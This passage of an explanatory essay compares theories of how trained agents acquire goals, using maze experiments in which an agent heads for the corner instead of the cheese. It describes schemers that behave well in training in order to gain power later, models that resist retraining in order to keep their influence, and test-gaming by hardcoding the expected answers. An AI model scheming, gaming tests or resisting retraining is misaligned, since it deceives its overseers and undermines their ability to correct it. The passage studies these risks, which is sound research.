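| Unfamiliar situations | A value should still count far from where it formed | Does badly when the cheese is far from the training region |
| Trade-offs | The choice should depend on what the agent gains and gives up | Probably fails: cheese that merely looks close seems to attract the mouse more |
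| Internal cause | Changing where the network registers the target should redirect the agent | Partly passes: editing one channel often steers the mouse |

The mouse seems to have something more flexible than a reflex but much narrower than a value in the ordinary sense.

Perhaps no set of tests could be conclusive. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a behavioural approach, which attributes goals to a system whenever this helps explain and predict its behaviour, and a mechanistic approach, which looks for distinct internal states that correspond to goals. It concludes that there is no objective way to measure goal-directedness.

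Finding an explicit objective inside a system would not by itself show that the system will pursue that objective by any means available. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the planner would find some that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope see no reason to expect the planner to blackmail administrators or hack its own server, even though it contains an explicit score for avoiding lawsuits.

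### Shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope first applied shard theory to people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, describes human values as "shards", which are influences on decisions, formed by past reinforcement and activated by certain contexts. When a friend smiles, for example, a person's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend. Similar situations later activate the resulting shard.

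LawrenceC's critical summary from December 2022 lists nine theses of the theory, and the maze experiments can test what several of them claim about rewards. On this theory, most shards attach to concepts in the agent's model of the world, such as juice, and not to raw sensations. Which shards form is supposed to depend heavily on the order of experience but, according to some proponents, only a little on the network's architecture. The theory also implies that a developer who understood the process well enough could choose a schedule of rewards that reliably produces good values.

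The account of reward comes from Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which LawrenceC calls probably the first real shard theory post. The essay is mainly about policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that agents trained this way won't necessarily seek reward itself. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the computations active at the time are mostly about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those. The robot would start seeking reward itself only if thoughts about reward were already influencing its actions. This agrees with the update rule, in which reward multiplies a gradient that depends on the network's existing weights.

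Turner also concluded from the mouse that the network had learned several goals, not all of which would maximise reward on their own. When the cheese can be anywhere in the 5×5 block, "go to the corner" does not maximise reward, because a mouse that stops at the corner will usually miss the cheese, but the network learned a tendency to go there anyway. Turner used this result to argue against the common view that reward first selects the policies that maximise it and inductive bias only chooses among them.

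The argument is right about the separate tendencies, but the policy as a whole reached the cheese almost every time in training, and a detour through the corner reduces the return by only about 1%. The result therefore refutes only a strict version of the view, in which training eliminates every policy that is even slightly suboptimal. One commenter doubted that anyone holds that version, since it would imply that networks simply memorise their training data.

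Shard theory predicted the mouse's behaviour to some extent, but the result does not favour it over a simpler guess about habits. LawrenceC suggested that researchers should be able to find shards in agents like the mouse, and the maze team then found separate influences whose strength depended on the context. Other people expected this too. Before publishing, the team invited readers to forecast its results. Four readers estimated the chance that the network was planning towards a single objective; three said 10% and one said 0.5%. One of the four, who guessed that the mouse had a built-in habit of going up and to the right, gave a 90% chance that cheese nearer the corner would attract it more, but only a 35% chance that the distance between the fork and the corner would have a similar effect. The regressions agreed with both forecasts.

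Peli, a member of the team, found the mouse's behaviour easier to describe in terms of shards than as the pursuit of fixed aims. But Peli pointed out that the mouse's choices at the decision square could come either from priorities that change as it moves or from fixed but unusual ones.

Starting the mouse further along the path might help distinguish shard theory from planning with fixed values. Suppose the mouse clearly prefers the corner when it is at the fork, and an experimenter then starts it five steps along the path to the cheese. The cheese is now five steps nearer and the corner five steps further away. With the discount factor used in training, this changes their relative value by only about 1%, so a planner with fixed values for both should turn back. A mouse that went on to the cheese would be responding to its new surroundings, as shard theory suggests.

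The other experiments give the theory mixed support:

- Brown and Young's agents kept preferences from a first goal after it stopped earning reward, which fits the thesis about the order of experience. But the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning has the same implication and also predicts blocking, which does not follow from the bare claim that reward strengthens whatever led to it.
- If shards are strongest in situations like those that formed them, mice from wider cheese regions should depend less on how close the cheese is to the corner. The regressions on thirteen mice showed no such decline, though they are weak evidence without the intercepts.
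- The agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on yellow lines often relied on a single colour channel, which is closer to a raw sensation than to a concept. Perhaps these networks were too small to have a model of the world for a shard to attach to.
- The late layers of the mouse's network do not keep the two tendencies apart, since the direction signals described in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* serve both.

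The claim about architecture looks weakest. One-layer and two-layer Transformers learned different bracket rules from the same strings. LawrenceC gives a similar example from clock arithmetic, which networks can learn by combining waves of several frequencies. A one-layer Transformer used three to five main frequencies, while a different kind of network with about as many weights used up to 50. Even among the Transformers, the frequencies varied with the random seed. Larger networks may be more alike, but there is little evidence for that yet.

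It is also hard to say what would refute the theory as a whole. LawrenceC notes that there is no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one, so someone could explain almost any context-dependent behaviour in terms of shards after seeing it. The clearest evidence against the theory would be agents that had the same preferences after long training on the same final rewards, whatever they had learned before.

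### The reward-maximiser view

The opposing view is that stronger learners approach a single goal that fits the reward. LawrenceC, who is sympathetic to both sides, gives this argument for it. Reinforcement learning selects for agents that earn more reward. As the range of training tasks widens, fewer irrelevant features accompany reward in all of them, so an agent that pursues an imperfect proxy should lose out to one that pursues some representation of the reward. Treating reward as the agent's target would then be a good approximation for most purposes, even if it is not strictly true.

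The argument could be about the thing that earns reward, such as the cheese, or about the reward signal itself. The mazes can only test the claim about cheese, because the picture of the maze given to the network never shows the reward. Turner's essay is about the signal, and defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A language model that passes a test by writing the expected answers into its program may or may not have this preference, because many different motivations could lead it to pass the test in this unintended way.

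Turner has since become less confident that language models won't pursue reward. These models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that an untrained robot would not have. Turner still expects that ordinary training won't lead a model to pursue reward above all else.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, cites the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is most convincing for programs that plan, because a program that searches possible futures for the one with the highest predicted reward is aiming at reward in a way that a PPO policy is not. Turner suggests that the deciding factor is probably how much of the computation comes from search while the agent is acting.

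Selection also has a practical limit, because training can't reinforce behavior that never occurs. In the discussion under LawrenceC's summary, Turner illustrated this with a hypothetical glitch in the video game StarCraft that gave a million points for a sequence of 300 precise actions. Even if the agent took each correct action with a probability of 90%, it would complete the sequence about once in 50 trillion attempts. The agent would therefore go on playing normally and earn far less than the maximum.

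The measurements support a moderate version of the view. Longer training made Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents less likely to pursue the proxy, as we would expect if training were slowly removing policies that earn less reward. But one of Zhao and colleagues' language models settled on a less accurate answer format and lost accuracy overall, even though it was rewarded only for correct answers. The evidence against the view would be stronger if separate, context-bound tendencies survived very long training on a very wide range of tasks.

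### The DreamerV3 dispute

A commenter on Peli's post objected that the mouse was too weak an agent to support conclusions about more capable ones. As performance improves, the commenter predicted, "an agent that finds cheese" will become a simpler and more accurate description than a set of shards. The commenter proposed testing this with DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to train the part that chooses actions. They expected DreamerV3, trained on the same mazes, to find the cheese more often than the mouse, which found it roughly 70% of the time. They were willing to bet at even odds that it would succeed more than 90% of the time, and put the chance of more than 99% at about 20%.

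Turner replied that the mouse was not weak, since it got the cheese in nearly every training episode, as did a network with a quarter as many channels per layer. Turner would not have been surprised if DreamerV3 beat 70%, but would have been somewhat surprised by more than 90% and very surprised by more than 99%. The two discussed a bet, and the commenter offered a small bounty to run the experiment, but no one seems to have published a result.

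The experiment would be a poor test of the reward-maximiser view anyway. Training always puts the cheese in the top-right block, so a policy that earns the maximum reward in every training maze could do anything when the cheese is at the bottom left. A stronger learner might get closer to that maximum, but the training rewards would still not determine its behaviour when the cheese is elsewhere. If DreamerV3 scored 95%, this would show that its network and world model have an inductive bias towards a general way of finding cheese. A score of 60% would also be compatible with perfect performance in training.

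Spreading the cheese over more places is a better test because it changes what the rewards favour, and researchers have partly run this test. Turner reported that even the mouse trained with cheese in a 15×15 region sometimes went to the corner. That region covers the whole of many smaller mazes, but only 36% of the squares in a 25×25 maze, all of them towards the top right. The mouse's remaining tendency to go to the corner could therefore still come from the rewards.

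Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments came closer to a full test, though they used smaller mazes and a different network. With ordinary training, their agents stopped misgeneralising once the cheese could be anywhere in the maze in about 10% of levels. Varying the cheese's position widely enough therefore probably removes most of the tendency to go to the corner, but nobody seems to have measured how much of it remains in the original network when the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere in mazes of every size.

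### Counting and simplicity arguments

Other theories attribute more of an agent's values to inductive bias. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* applies this to schemers, meaning AIs that perform well in training only to gain power later for their own ends. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since almost any such goal would give it a reason to behave well during training. There are in that sense more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

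Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, has made related arguments from simplicity, which he measures by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm. Carlsmith finds many discussions of simplicity too vague about what the word means and how training is supposed to select for it.

Belrose and Pope reply that a parallel argument leads to a conclusion known to be false. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers. Such networks learn to add, even though almost all the functions that fit those 992 sums give wrong answers to most of the others. Counting those functions would lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on new ones. Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to treat every possible outcome as equally probable without a reason.

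The chance that training produces an unintended goal depends on how likely each such goal is, not just on how many fit the training rewards. Suppose that 1,000 unintended goals fit the rewards as well as the intended one does. If training is 100,000 times less likely to find each of them than the intended goal, their combined chance is about 1%. If it is only ten times less likely, their combined chance is about 99%.

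In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes defended a version of the argument that does weigh the possibilities. He argued that a proper count already favours simple solutions, because a short specification leaves the rest of a program free to vary and so many complete programs satisfy it. Such a count would not predict that networks memorise. Byrnes added that a capable schemer could give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so good performance would do little to narrow down the goals. As he acknowledges, the CoinRun agents are far from capable of such scheming, so the maze and coin experiments can't test the argument about schemers.

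The measurements are evidence against a cruder argument, that training will almost certainly produce a wrong goal because so many goals fit the training data. A reviewer of the essay pointed to the CoinRun agents trained with 2% of coins in random places. A vast number of strange rules would fit those levels, yet the agents mostly learned to get the coin.

Counting the alternatives seems to work when they are symmetrical. On black backgrounds, nothing favoured the red channel over the green one, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents split about evenly between them.

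Inductive bias has a poor record so far of predicting results in advance. The suggestion that agents prefer whatever is easier to learn explains why the CoinRun agent moved right, but only after the fact. Ramanauskas and Şimşek predicted from the colour channels that agents trained on a red line would all behave alike, but they did not. The broader claim that inductive bias matters is much better supported, since agents with the same kind of training ended up with different preferences. That claim would be doubtful if tendencies under one reward distribution stayed the same across many seeds and very different architectures.

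Belrose and Pope favour what they call goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is just a way of summarising behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. If every dot the frog meets is a fly, they say, the question need not have a precise answer. The yellow-line experiments are a version of this puzzle in which researchers separated the two features and saw what the agents did. The agents' choices were often consistent, but differed between agents that had behaved almost identically in training. This is compatible with goal reductionism, but it makes an agent's goals harder to predict than the essay suggests. Belrose and Pope do list as an open question which learned patterns become more influential in unfamiliar situations.

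### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes a framework that can accommodate most of these views. It treats an AI's decisions as the result of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern's influence is how much the action probabilities would change if someone removed it, which is close to what the edits to the mouse's channels measured. Patterns gain influence when the behaviour they cause leads training to strengthen them. The prediction for a pattern combines this selection pressure with a prior, which covers everything else that affects how likely the pattern is, including pretraining and simplicity.

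Three kinds of motivation do equally well under selection in the basic model. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely tied to gaining influence. Schemers want something that influence would later help them get. "Kludges" are mixtures of narrower drives that together produce the most rewarded behaviour, much as shard theory would suggest. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen stresses that all three can behave identically in training but very differently afterwards. If they earn the same reward, selection doesn't change their relative influence, so the prior determines it.

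Developers could distinguish between some of the motivations a model might have by using what Mallen and Shlegeris call honest tests, in which the developers credibly offer the model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward should accept, while one that wants to keep its influence should refuse because accepting would lead the developers to retrain it.

Selection and the prior each explain part of the mouse's behavior. Suppose that going straight to the cheese earns 0.8% more than going through the corner, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of the two routes by the ratio of their returns. A mouse that started out taking the detour ten times as often would start to favor the direct route after about 290 rounds. Selection may well have removed most detours inside the training region this way. But the mouse never trained with cheese at the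 bottom left, so its behavior in that case comes from the prior and from side effects of what it learned elsewhere.

A large weakness of the basic model is that it describes one typical episode and ignores the order of training. Mallen and Shlegeris say the model won't be very helpful if each change depends heavily on the patterns already present. Brown and Young's results give a rough idea of how much order matters. They used agents trained in one stage to predict the behavior of agents trained in two. The version of their model that ignored order kept 91% of the full model's improvement over chance, while the version that used only the last stage kept 59%. In those mazes, then, a theory can leave out the order and lose only a modest amount of predictive power, but it needs to include the earlier rewards.

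The model is consistent with MacDiarmid and colleagues' prompt comparison only if the effect of permission comes from the prior, in this case from pretraining. Pretraining has an even larger role in Anthropic's persona selection model, in which an AI assistant is one of many characters that a language model can play.

Such flexibility makes the framework hard to refute. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their definition of a motivation could describe any behaviour, so it only rules something out once someone has specified the prior. They make one fairly definite forecast, that general motivations should gain on narrow ones as training covers more kinds of task, because general motivations also work in tasks for which the agent has no special drive yet. The model would lose support if agents kept adding narrow drives however varied their training became. Mallen also warns that the model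 leaves out reflection, which may be the main influence on the motivations of more capable AIs.

### Experiments that would separate the theories

Some of the experiments below already have partial results. The entries for shard theory include the disputed thesis that architecture matters little.

| Experiment | Shard theory | Reward-maximiser view | Inductive bias | Behavioural selection | Result so far |
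|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same final rewards, different earlier ones | Preferences stay different | They converge with enough training | Depends on the network | No difference in the basic model | Different after two stages |
| Same rewards, different architectures | Similar tendencies | Similar if both learn well | Different tendencies | Different if the priors differ | Different in small networks |
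| Many more kinds of rewarded task | More tendencies, tied to contexts | One general goal | The simplest goal that covers them all | General motivations gain | No clear test |
| DreamerV3 with cheese in the 5×5 block | Probably below 90% | Probably above 90% | Depends on the network | Depends on the prior | None published |
| Mouse started on the path to the cheese | Often goes on to the cheese | Turns back if it preferred the corner | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | None published |

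Starting the mouse on the path to the cheese would be the easiest experiment, because it needs only the existing network and a few hundred mazes. Changing the earlier rewards would probably reveal more if the second stage were much longer. It would also help to test the agents at intervals and to add the old goal to the second-stage mazes as a distractor, so that pursuing it wasted time. Brown and Young's second stage usually leaves the old goal out. On the reward-maximiser view, the old preference should keep shrinking until it no longer reduces the agent's reward. Shard theory allows for that, but also predicts that the preference will last longer in situations the second stage never covers, such as mazes with a different layout.
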